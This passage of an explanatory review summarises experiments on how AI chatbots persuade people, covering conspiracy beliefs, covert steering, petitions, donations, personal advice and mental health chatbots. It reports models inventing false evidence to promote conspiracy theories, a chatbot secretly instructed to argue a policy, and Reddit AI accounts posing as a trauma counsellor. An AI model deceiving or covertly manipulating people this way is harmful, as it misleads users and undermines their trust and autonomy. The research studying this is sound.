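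Halving the length of the replies made no substantial difference, which seems to conflict with the claim-density account. However, only 137 people received the shorter replies, and the researchers had planned the experiment to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller loss. The cut was also much smaller than in the British experiment, where the slowed-down AI lost more than four-fifths of its words per message.

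A single message worked as well as a conversation, although conversations had clearly beaten single messages in the study of 42,000 people. This is probably because the chatbot wrote the message in reply to the participant's own reasons. An important benefit of conversation may be that it reveals a person's reasons, so a chatbot given these reasons at the start may not need many turns.

### Do the claims have to be true?

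Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims a chatbot made predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims alone (R² of 0.75 for accurate claims), which suggests that people are not good at spotting falsehoods. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This is understandable, since few people can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

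Experiments on conspiracy theories test chatbots' persuasiveness more directly. In the first, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, and their belief fell by about 20%. Many researchers had assumed that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs. The result was encouraging, but the experiment did not show whether the chatbot had succeeded because it was right.

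Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, therefore had chatbots argue both sides. Their 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for it or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size was too small to distinguish from chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results. (These experiments had no neutral chat. The researchers relied on earlier work in which such chats left belief almost unchanged.)

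Large shifts in belief were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. But participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and as having better arguments.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. This was partly because in 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote the theory, it kept about two-thirds of its usual effect by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Having to be accurate therefore limits how a persuader can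 argue for something false, even though listeners barely notice whether individual claims are true.

Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points when they were allowed to invent evidence. Between 41% (Claude) and 89% (Gemini) of their claims were false, and Claude had the largest effect. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

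The false beliefs were easy to correct, at least in the short term. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the chatbot's false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to below its original level. But a company that deployed a misleading chatbot would have no reason to provide that second conversation.

### Why people argue back less

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a different reason why chatbots persuade, which is that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI. Participants debated a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed that their partner was a human. Those who believed it was a chatbot argued back less and were persuaded more.

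Other participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought it held no real opinions or had a fixed position. Tomaino concludes that people see little point in arguing with something that cannot change its mind, so they resist its arguments less. This is an exception to Reeves and Nass's theory that people respond to computers just as they do to each other.

It is less certain that arguing less made participants easier to persuade. The experimenters controlled what participants believed about their partner but not how much they argued, and someone who is already half convinced also argues less. The label also cannot explain the AI's lead over debaters and canvassers, because participants in those comparisons did not know what they were talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of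 objections. That could reduce arguing whatever people believe about their partner.

### How long the change lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in their first three studies for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead over the humans had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still statistically significant.

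The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but it is some evidence that participants were not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since people are unlikely to keep that up for ten months. The remaining effect is small, however, and comparing groups straight after a conversation greatly overstates how differently people will think the following year.

Conspiracy beliefs may recover more slowly. Linch notes that the drop Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 was still there two months later. People who have learned that a particular piece of evidence is false may find it harder to return to their old view than people who have heard one side of a policy debate. But two months is much shorter than ten, so the difference may be due only to timing.

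### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In the standard experiment, researchers pay people to discuss an assigned topic, whereas everyday users choose what to discuss. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a company could change its users' views by secretly instructing its chatbot to argue for a policy.

The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot that could search the web and remember users' preferences, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everybody. The instruction limited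 it to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally, such as when somebody asked about jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. During the final survey, people in one of these two groups each had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as in a standard experiment.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The single overt conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, the covert persuasion shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21.

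One explanation is dilution. Although the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of them. After five weeks, just a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which brought the total to 60% by the end. If the instruction affected only people who were exposed, the average effect on each of them was:

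0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

This is still less than a sixth of 0.36. If each exposed person had moved as far as people did in the overt conversation, the whole group would have moved by 0.36 × 0.60, or about 0.22. Velez and colleagues had also planned a stricter version of the calculation, which counts only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side and gives 0.068. Dilution therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

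The covert arguments were also brief, with sentences naming basic income totalling about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. This fits the claim-density account, since a passing remark has room for only one or two claims. But more frequent remarks did not obviously help. People whose earlier conversations had suggested many openings for the subject encountered the arguments more than twice as often as people with few openings, yet did not change their minds any more than they did.

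Timing explains some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the overt conversation, but people in the covert group might have last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, the effect per exposed person was about 0.14, or two-fifths of the overt effect. This comparison is less reliable because it depends on who happened to talk about money that day. If the overt effect faded to a seventh of its original size, as the AI's did in the British follow-up, it would fall to about 0.05. The headline ratio of ten to one therefore compares a fresh effect with a partly faded one. The ratio would probably have narrowed with time, but the researchers cancelled a later survey that could have tested this.

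Users whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were also slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. If a company made its chatbot argue harder or more often, more users would notice. But the researchers deliberately kept their instruction mild and did not train the model to persuade, so a determined company might achieve more.

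### The dispute over reach

Sceptics think that experiments greatly exaggerate the influence chatbots have outside them. Simon argues that being persuasive is the easy part and that getting people's attention is hard. Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found hardly any. One campaign that sent voters text messages from a chatbot reported that 1.7% replied. Of those, between 10% and 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Out of 10,000 voters, that is 170 replies and between 17 and 34 long conversations. (People in the experiments changed their minds in about 14 minutes, so some of the shorter exchanges may have worked too.)

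Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because advertisements are not conversations and many other things influence voters. Polls were also wrong by about four points in key races, so a one-point effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Foreign influence operations are a better test, because their operators have few scruples about lying. None of the five operations described in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience.

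Those who take the risk more seriously reply that the experiments may understate what a chatbot can do, because researchers have to follow ethical rules that propagandists can ignore. Linch cites a test by researchers in Zurich on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of their opinions. Accounts run by an AI did better than about 98% of the forum's human users, and some lied about who they were, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor. The readers did not know they were in an experiment, so this is evidence from outside the laboratory. But they had come to the forum to have their views challenged, which removes the obstacle Simon considers most important. Linch, too, gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world, and rates current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense.

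Another argument for concern is that chatbots could make persuasion cheaper. Simon reports an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is meaningful but much smaller than the low price of running a chatbot might suggest, because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people.

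Chatbots that people already use have less trouble reaching an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. The share of political conversations is small. Velez and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, in which about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and almost 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues of any kind. Because so many people use chatbots, a small share is still a lot of conversations, and Velez and colleagues accept that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

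Both sides largely agree about what happens once a long conversation has begun. They disagree about how often people will have one on a subject on which somebody else wants to influence them, and about whether the effects add up. The little evidence on repetition suggests that they may not. Weekly surveys in the field experiment gave no clear sign that the covert effect was growing, and *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people stayed partly anchored to their first opinions even after repeated arguments from an AI.

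Reaching people is less of a problem for a chatbot with a stated purpose. Someone who signs up for an exercise chatbot has already agreed to talk about exercise, and a student who opens a tutoring program expects to hear about algebra. These users are more like the participants in a standard experiment than like voters who ignore a text message. But many of them already believe what the chatbot would argue, so it has less room to change their opinions.

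## Does a chatbot that changes minds also change actions?

A chatbot can change what people do without changing their opinions. For example, it might get someone who has wanted trees protected for years, but has never signed a petition about it, to sign one. Another chatbot might win over someone who disliked the petition and still not get a signature. An experiment that measured only opinions would show an effect only for the second chatbot.

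### Signing a real petition

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did straight after a conversation. They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with a total of 14,779 UK adults. They randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions from organisations such as the Woodland Trust, Compassion in World Farming and the Electoral Reform Society. Participants rated their support for the petition on a seven-point scale. About four-fifths then talked for about seven minutes with a language model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest, the active control group, discussed a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics.

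Afterwards, everyone had the chance to sign a petition. People who said they were willing could go on to a page where they entered their first name, surname and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation, and clicked a button. Their details went to the real petition. They could skip the page or give up halfway, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step. A question about intentions would also have counted people who meant to sign but did not finish.

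Persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in 2025 and by 19.7 in 2026. The larger effect in 2026 is hard to interpret because that experiment used newer models, new instructions and some different petitions. With the one set of instructions used in both experiments, the effect still grew from about 12 points to 16, so the new instructions probably do not explain the whole difference.

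Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed earlier randomised experiments on petition signing, including some with face-to-face canvassers. The earlier results varied widely, but their own effects were similar to many of them and larger than others. However, no group in their experiments read an ordinary written appeal, so it is unclear how much of the effect a good page on the organisation's website would have achieved without a conversation.

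The 2025 experiment recorded three other acts as well.

| Act | What it cost the participant | Effect of the persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | A name, an email address and future emails | 12.8 points more people signed |
| Leaving the money raised with the petition's organisation when offered a switch to another charity | Nothing | 11.3 points more people left it there |
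| Donating from a study bonus of between 50p and £4 | Any part of the bonus | 4.9 points more of the bonus, or about 8p |
| Clicking the screen up to 100 times to earn the organisation 3p a click | Tedious effort | 2.3 more clicks, worth about 7p |

The effects are in different units, so they cannot be ranked exactly, but the conversations had sizeable effects on the two acts that were free and took little effort, and small effects on the two that required money or work. The clicking result was no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty was excluded. Money and effort are probably not the only influences, though. In 2026, participants could direct 25p of the researchers' money to the organisation, to another charity or to neither. This cost them nothing, but the conversations increased the share who chose the organisation by only 6.1 points.

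### Do the same conversations change both?

Opinions are much easier to measure than actions. If the chatbots that change opinions most also produced the most signatures, researchers could learn which chatbots change behaviour by measuring opinions alone. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this in 2025 by comparing 15 versions of the chatbot, made up of five language models with three kinds of instruction each. For each version, they calculated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In 2026 they compared eight persuasion strategies and found a correlation of 0.18.

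Each version or strategy provides only one data point, however many people talked with it, so these correlations rest on 15 points in the 2025 experiment and eight in the 2026 one. The usual formula gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, respectively. The 2025 result makes a very close relationship unlikely but is consistent with a moderate one, while the 2026 result is consistent with even a strong one.

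The design also made a relationship hard to detect. All eight strategies in 2026 raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. With about 1,000 people per strategy, chance alone could move each figure by up to three points in either direction. So even if a strategy's effect on opinions did influence signing, there was little variation in signing for it to explain. These correlations are also across strategies, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

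The researchers got firmer evidence by telling the models to supply facts about the issue. These instructions greatly increase the number of checkable claims, and that number predicted changes of opinion in the experiments on policy questions. In 2025 the instructions raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. But they raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for the random instructions. In 2026 supplying facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for winning signatures, adding 16.2 points compared with an average of about 20 for the others.

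In the 2025 experiment, the versions of the chatbot from which participants said they learned more had larger effects on opinions (a correlation of 0.87) but not on signing (−0.15). The confidence intervals for these two correlations do not overlap, even with only 15 data points. The 2026 figures were almost the same, at 0.85 and −0.16. Facts still produced a large increase of 16 points, but they were no better than other approaches at getting people to sign.

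### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues explain this with a distinction from election research between persuading people who disagree and mobilising people who already agree. In their experiments, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who had.

Take the petition to end the suffering of mother pigs. A pig farmer might begin at 2 on the seven-point scale, hear some unfamiliar facts and move to 4. That is a large change of opinion, but someone at 4 has no particular reason to sign. A vegetarian who begins at 7 has no room to move up the scale and may learn nothing new, yet might sign within a minute of being asked. Facts about pig farming would affect the farmer's rating more than the vegetarian's signature. (The researchers checked whether the top of the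 scale had produced the pattern by hiding changes among supporters, and concluded that it had not.)

If supporters mainly need a push, strategies aimed at action should work better than facts about the issue. The 2026 results fit this, though the differences were modest. Having the model help people plan when, where and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points. Leading people from shared values to a stated intention and then to a pledge raised it by 20.6. Other strategies appealed to emotion, to the regret people might feel if they did nothing, or to their sense of themselves as people who act on their values. A model that could choose among all the techniques did best, at 23.7 points. Since every strategy worked, much of the effect may have come from spending several minutes on the cause and being encouraged to sign, which all the strategies had in common.

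This matters for chatbots with a stated purpose, such as promoting exercise, whose users mostly agree with them already. The petition experiments suggest that a conversation can get people who already agree to act. But the researchers paid everyone to take part, and Velez and colleagues found that a chosen subject seldom comes up when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

### Giving money away

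Researchers were using charity donations to study persuasion in dialogue before today's language models existed. A donation is a convenient outcome because it is a real action and its amount can be measured exactly. In PersuasionForGood, a collection of conversations published in 2019, one human online worker tried to persuade another to give part of their pay to Save the Children. Developers used the conversations to build programs that could make such appeals.

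The comparison of AI with expert persuaders included a donation experiment for the same charity. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. In the experiment, 2,888 people had a written conversation with a canvasser, with the AI, or with an AI that discussed a neutral topic, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus.

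People who had talked with the AI gave 21.3p more than the control group (confidence interval 16.6p to 26.0p), and those who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6p more (1.5p to 11.6p). The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors gave about 13p more each. As in the policy debates, having to type may have held the canvassers back. The AI's success is consistent with the petition results about information, because its facts were about what a donation would do, not how bad child poverty is. Facts about what a donation would do give even people who already care a reason to act.

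In the September 2026 follow-up, about four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1 and let them choose again. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. People who had talked with the AI gave 1.4p more than those who had talked with a canvasser (interval −2.2p to 5.0p). Most of the original 14.7p gap had therefore disappeared, though a few pence could remain.

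Whether such fading matters depends on the act. A brief effect may be enough to secure one donation or one petition signature, since Save the Children keeps the money and the signature stays on the petition even if the person later loses interest. A charity that hopes for monthly donations, or a health service that wants patients to exercise, needs the effect to last.

A conversation about one act may also leave related acts unchanged. In *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 576 Americans talked about packaging and sustainable consumption with a text chatbot or one of four animated characters with voices, or had no conversation. Everyone then chose one product from each of four pairs in a simulated shop. The talking characters increased the number of low-packaging choices by 0.4 to 0.6 out of four, while the text chatbot had almost no effect. There was no sign that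 any of the conversations changed how much of a study bonus people pledged to a climate cause.

### Taking a chatbot's advice

People also ask chatbots for advice about their own lives, and following it can take much longer than signing a petition. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people from the UK. Participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their choice of health, careers or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them returned and reported whether they had followed its advice.

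The trial had nine groups. Eight received personal advice from versions of the chatbot that differed in how cautious their instructions were, how practical the advice was meant to be, and whether the chatbot had the participant's answers to earlier questionnaires. The ninth, a control group, talked with the chatbot about hobbies and interests.

Of the people who received personal advice from the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed it. The chatbot also made suggestions to people who talked about hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed those. These figures do not show how much the chatbot changed what people did, because no group discussed the same kind of problem without receiving advice. Someone advised to update their CV, for example, might have done so that week anyway.

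The result also relies on self-reports. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered, or said yes because it seemed the right answer. Also, someone who went to bed early twice and someone who changed their sleeping habits could both truthfully say they had followed advice to sleep more.

People still reported following the advice at high rates when more was at stake. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it, and the rate did not differ detectably between advice with minor consequences and advice with major ones. People may trust a chatbot too readily with serious decisions, or those with serious problems may have asked for, or received, advice they could sensibly follow. The trial cannot separate these explanations because the researchers did not assign problems or advice at random.

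Giving the chatbot access to participants' questionnaire answers raised the reported rate of following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Because access was assigned at random, this comparison gives better evidence of cause, at least for what people report. The increase may have occurred because advice that fits a person's circumstances is easier to follow.

Following the advice did not lastingly improve people's well-being. Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires on mood and well-being into one score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared and both groups had roughly returned to their starting scores. People who said they had followed the advice had improved more than those who said they had not, but this was just as true after conversations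 about hobbies. Those who reported following the advice may have been more motivated from the start, or more inclined to answer every question positively. The trial covered one conversation with one model, so it does not rule out a benefit from longer use or from a program designed for mental health.

### Five days of advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied repeated chatbot use in *Tailored to you*. Their 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The chatbot had access to earlier conversations in one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire in another, and no information about the participant in the control group.

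The researchers measured "advice uptake" by asking people every day how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that they would act on that day's advice. This measures intention, and the researchers did not check whether people followed the advice. In the control group, agreement rose by about 0.08 points a day, or a third of a point between the first day and the last. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether people had come to trust its advice or just found the later topics easier to act on.

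On the first day, both groups with a personalised chatbot were less willing to act on its advice than the control group, by 0.34 and 0.39 points, which looks like the opposite of what Luettgau and colleagues found. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know about a person too soon. However, the chatbot with a memory had no stored information on the first day, so knowledge about the participant cannot explain that group's reluctance. The personalised versions also had different instructions, which may have changed how they gave advice. Among people whose chatbot had a profile, the gap had roughly halved by the fifth day.

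Akbulut and colleagues recorded some behaviour during the conversations by counting the personal details in people's messages. Over the five days, the count rose faster among people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but they did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the others did. If people can share more about themselves without noticing, their reports of what they did weeks after a conversation deserve some caution too.

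### Costly and repeated acts

Chatbots can get people to do small things at the end of a conversation, such as signing something, donating or choosing a product. In one condition of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of participants picked a sponsored product after a chatbot had promoted it. These acts are quick, happen while the conversation is fresh and need doing only once.

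The petition experiments provide the best evidence of this kind because the researchers observed a real act, but they provide the least evidence about more demanding acts. The weak effects on donating and clicking suggest that persuasion has less influence as acts become more demanding. None of the petition experiments tested this directly by making a petition harder to sign for some participants than for others. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that their results can be assumed to hold for vaccination or dieting. In the donation experiment, the researchers repeated the choice once, without repeating the conversation, and found no lasting effect. It is unknown whether people would keep agreeing or grow tired of being asked if a charity or health service had its chatbot ask every week.

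The advice trial followed people for several weeks and covered some decisions with serious consequences, but researchers could not confirm what anyone did. The five-day study repeated the conversation but measured only intentions. To learn whether a chatbot can get people to keep doing something difficult, researchers need to record the behaviour repeatedly without relying on what people say about it. Trials of health habits come closest, because a phone or pedometer can count steps every day for months.

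## Do mental health self-help chatbots help people feel better?

Self-help chatbots are designed to encourage people who feel depressed or anxious to do difficult things, such as questioning their gloomy thoughts or going out when they would rather stay in bed. People often have to do these things many times before they feel better. On average, people who use a chatbot for a few weeks report slightly less depression than people who get nothing. The advantage can disappear when the comparison group also gets something useful, and the effect on anxiety is less certain.

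### What happens in a session

Most of these chatbots use techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment that teaches people to notice and test unhelpful thoughts and to change what they do in response.

The session opens with a daily check-in, when the chatbot asks how the student feels. The answer helps it choose what to offer next, and over several weeks the answers form a record of the student's moods. If the student writes that they have failed an exam and will now fail their whole degree, an empathic reply would acknowledge how disappointing this must be after weeks of revision before suggesting anything.

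The chatbot then begins the exercise by asking the student to write down the most upsetting thought, "I'm going to fail my degree", and rate how strongly they believe it, say 90 out of 100. It asks for evidence for and against the thought. The student did fail this exam, but they passed the other four, and this one counts for a tenth of the year's mark. The chatbot might add that predicting a catastrophe from one event is a common error in thinking. The student writes a more balanced thought, that they are behind in one subject and need help with it, and rates the original thought again. If the rating has dropped to 50, they may feel a little better and think it worth emailing the tutor.

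A scripted chatbot's sympathetic replies have to be general enough to fit either a failed exam or a lost job, whereas a generative chatbot, which runs on a language model, can mention the exam itself. Not every program relies on CBT. In Flourish, an app launched in 2024, a generative chatbot called Sunnie follows the check-in and conversation with a short activity, such as listing three good things or complimenting someone. The app then awards badges, and it summarizes the user's moods each week.

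### Woebot, Therabot and Flourish

One of the earliest trials, reported in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), tested Woebot, a scripted chatbot, with 70 students aged 18 to 28 who said they had symptoms of depression and anxiety. For two weeks, 34 of them could have up to 20 sessions with Woebot, while the rest had a self-help e-book. According to *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, depression fell more with Woebot than with the e-book, by a standardised mean difference of 0.44. In a trial this small, the margin of error is nearly 0.5 either way, so the true effect could have been anything from negligible to large. The same review describes a later trial in which four weeks with Woebot reduced depression about as much as a CBT group led by a clinician.

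The first trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, and is reported in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025). The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Users each spent about six hours with it, according to Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

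News reports concentrated on how much Therabot's users improved. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* gives average reductions in symptoms of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorders. These figures compare users with their own earlier scores, but people on the waiting list, who didn't have the chatbot, also improved. After eight weeks, depressed people's scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by 7.9 points with Therabot and 4.2 points without it, so those without it improved more than half as much. The 3.7-point difference is still large for a self-help program.

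The Flourish app is meant for people who are not ill. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 486 students at three American colleges over six weeks in autumn 2024. One group was asked to use the app at least two days a week, and the other was put on a waiting list. Only 43% of the app group met that minimum throughout, though the analysis included everyone.

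By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those without it (an SMD of 0.33). They also gained slightly more in resilience and the sense of belonging on campus, and their loneliness fell faster. The two groups did not differ detectably in depression, anxiety or stress. Cachia and colleagues suggest that most of the students were too well for these to fall much, and that they used the app too little. Some of the benefits may be due to chance, because the researchers tested about a dozen outcomes and most of the benefits only just reached statistical significance. Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish and a third owns shares in it.

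### The average effect

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, combined 14 randomised trials of generative chatbots, including Therabot's. On average, the chatbots reduced depression, anxiety and other forms of distress by an SMD of 0.30, with a confidence interval from just above zero to 0.59. (They give a total of 6,314 participants, but the samples they list add up to only about 2,400, probably because the larger figure counts some people more than once.)

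Results varied widely between trials. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new, similar setting could be anywhere from −0.85, a serious harm, to 1.67, a very large benefit. One reason is that the trials had little in common. Some tested chatbots designed for therapy, while others tested a 20-minute chat with the companion program Replika, English-speaking practice for nervous language learners, or ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions before surgery. Zhang and colleagues rated none of the 14 trials as having a low risk of bias. They also found signs that trials with favourable results were more likely to be published, although correcting for this made the average less certain without lowering it.

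Three other reviews help in judging these results. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (2026) reports the figures of an earlier review. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) covers only chatbots based on CBT. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a November 2026 review of generative chatbots. In the table, positive numbers favour the chatbots, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

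| Trials reviewed | Effect on depression (SMD) | Effect on anxiety (SMD) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 trials of AI chatbots, 2016–2024 | 0.26 (0.17 to 0.34) | 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29) |
| 14 trials of generative chatbots, to March 2025 | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) |
| 10 trials of CBT chatbots | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| 20 trials of generative chatbots, November 2026 | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |

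All four reviews found some benefit for depression, but only the first clearly found one for anxiety. Because reviews of the same field share some trials, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. The November 2026 review includes the most trials of generative chatbots and has the smallest estimate for depression. With a more cautious calculation, the interval around that estimate included zero, and 14 of the review's 20 trials had a high risk of bias. On the 27-point questionnaire, where people's scores typically vary by about five points, an SMD of 0.21 is a difference of roughly one point.

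### Better than what?

Whether a chatbot looks effective can depend on the comparison group. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) divided 147 adults into three groups for three weeks. One group used ChatMind, a generative chatbot designed to help people find small steps towards solving a problem. The second talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the third only filled in questionnaires.

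Compared with questionnaires alone, ChatMind reduced depression by an SMD of 0.47 and ChatGPT by 0.44. The two chatbots did not differ detectably on any outcome. The benefit could therefore just as well have come from spending ten minutes three times a week describing a problem to something that replied sensibly as from ChatMind's therapeutic design, a possibility the trial could not have tested without the ChatGPT group. However, the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference between the chatbots, and neither had a clear effect on a second depression questionnaire or on anxiety.

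*An Automated Conversational Agent Self-Help Program* (Foran, Kubb and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial, with 1,345 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram. Most got Zenny, a scripted chatbot that messaged them daily on WhatsApp for a month and offered 40 short lessons on subjects such as relaxation and goal setting. The rest got links to three free websites with evidence-based advice. Well-being rose by an SMD of 0.26 with Zenny and 0.24 with the websites, and the groups did not differ detectably on either of the other two main measures.

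Foran and colleagues conclude that Zenny was as effective as the websites, but it is possible that neither did much. People tend to sign up for such a study when they feel worse than usual, and many would have felt better a month later without either one. The trial had no untreated group, so it could not measure how many. Either way, there was no sign that putting the advice into a conversation made it more effective.

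Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their 14 trials. Chatbots did better against waiting lists than against active controls, by an SMD of about 0.20, but with so few trials this difference could easily be due to chance. It shrank to 0.07 when the researchers adjusted for other differences between the trials. The active controls included routine care, which may have been minimal, so the comparison was a weak test of whether chatbots beat good alternatives.

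An active control can itself have disappointing results. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, 2026) reports a trial in which 995 distressed university students received 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a place on a waiting list. According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), students with Kai ended up 2.2 points below both other groups on a 21-point anxiety questionnaire, and most of that advantage remained three months later. For depression, Kai beat the waiting list by 2.0 points, but HCPLive reports that it did not clearly beat group therapy.

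*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports group averages for 977 students, probably mostly the same people. Anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 with Kai and rose from 7.5 to 8.7 in both the therapy group and the waiting-list group. More than half of Kai's lead therefore came from other students getting worse. That could still be a real benefit, if the months of the trial were stressful and Kai protected its users. But the group therapy left students as anxious as the waiting list did, so it was easy to outperform. The lead researcher is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai. *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, in Psychiatric News, reports that about 35% of each group had dropped out by the follow-up.

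### What does the warmth contribute?

Zhang and colleagues' review appears to contain strong evidence that warmth helps. The average effect was 0.77 for socially oriented chatbots, which mainly offer company or emotional support, and almost zero (0.01) for task-oriented ones, which mainly give information or guide people through exercises.

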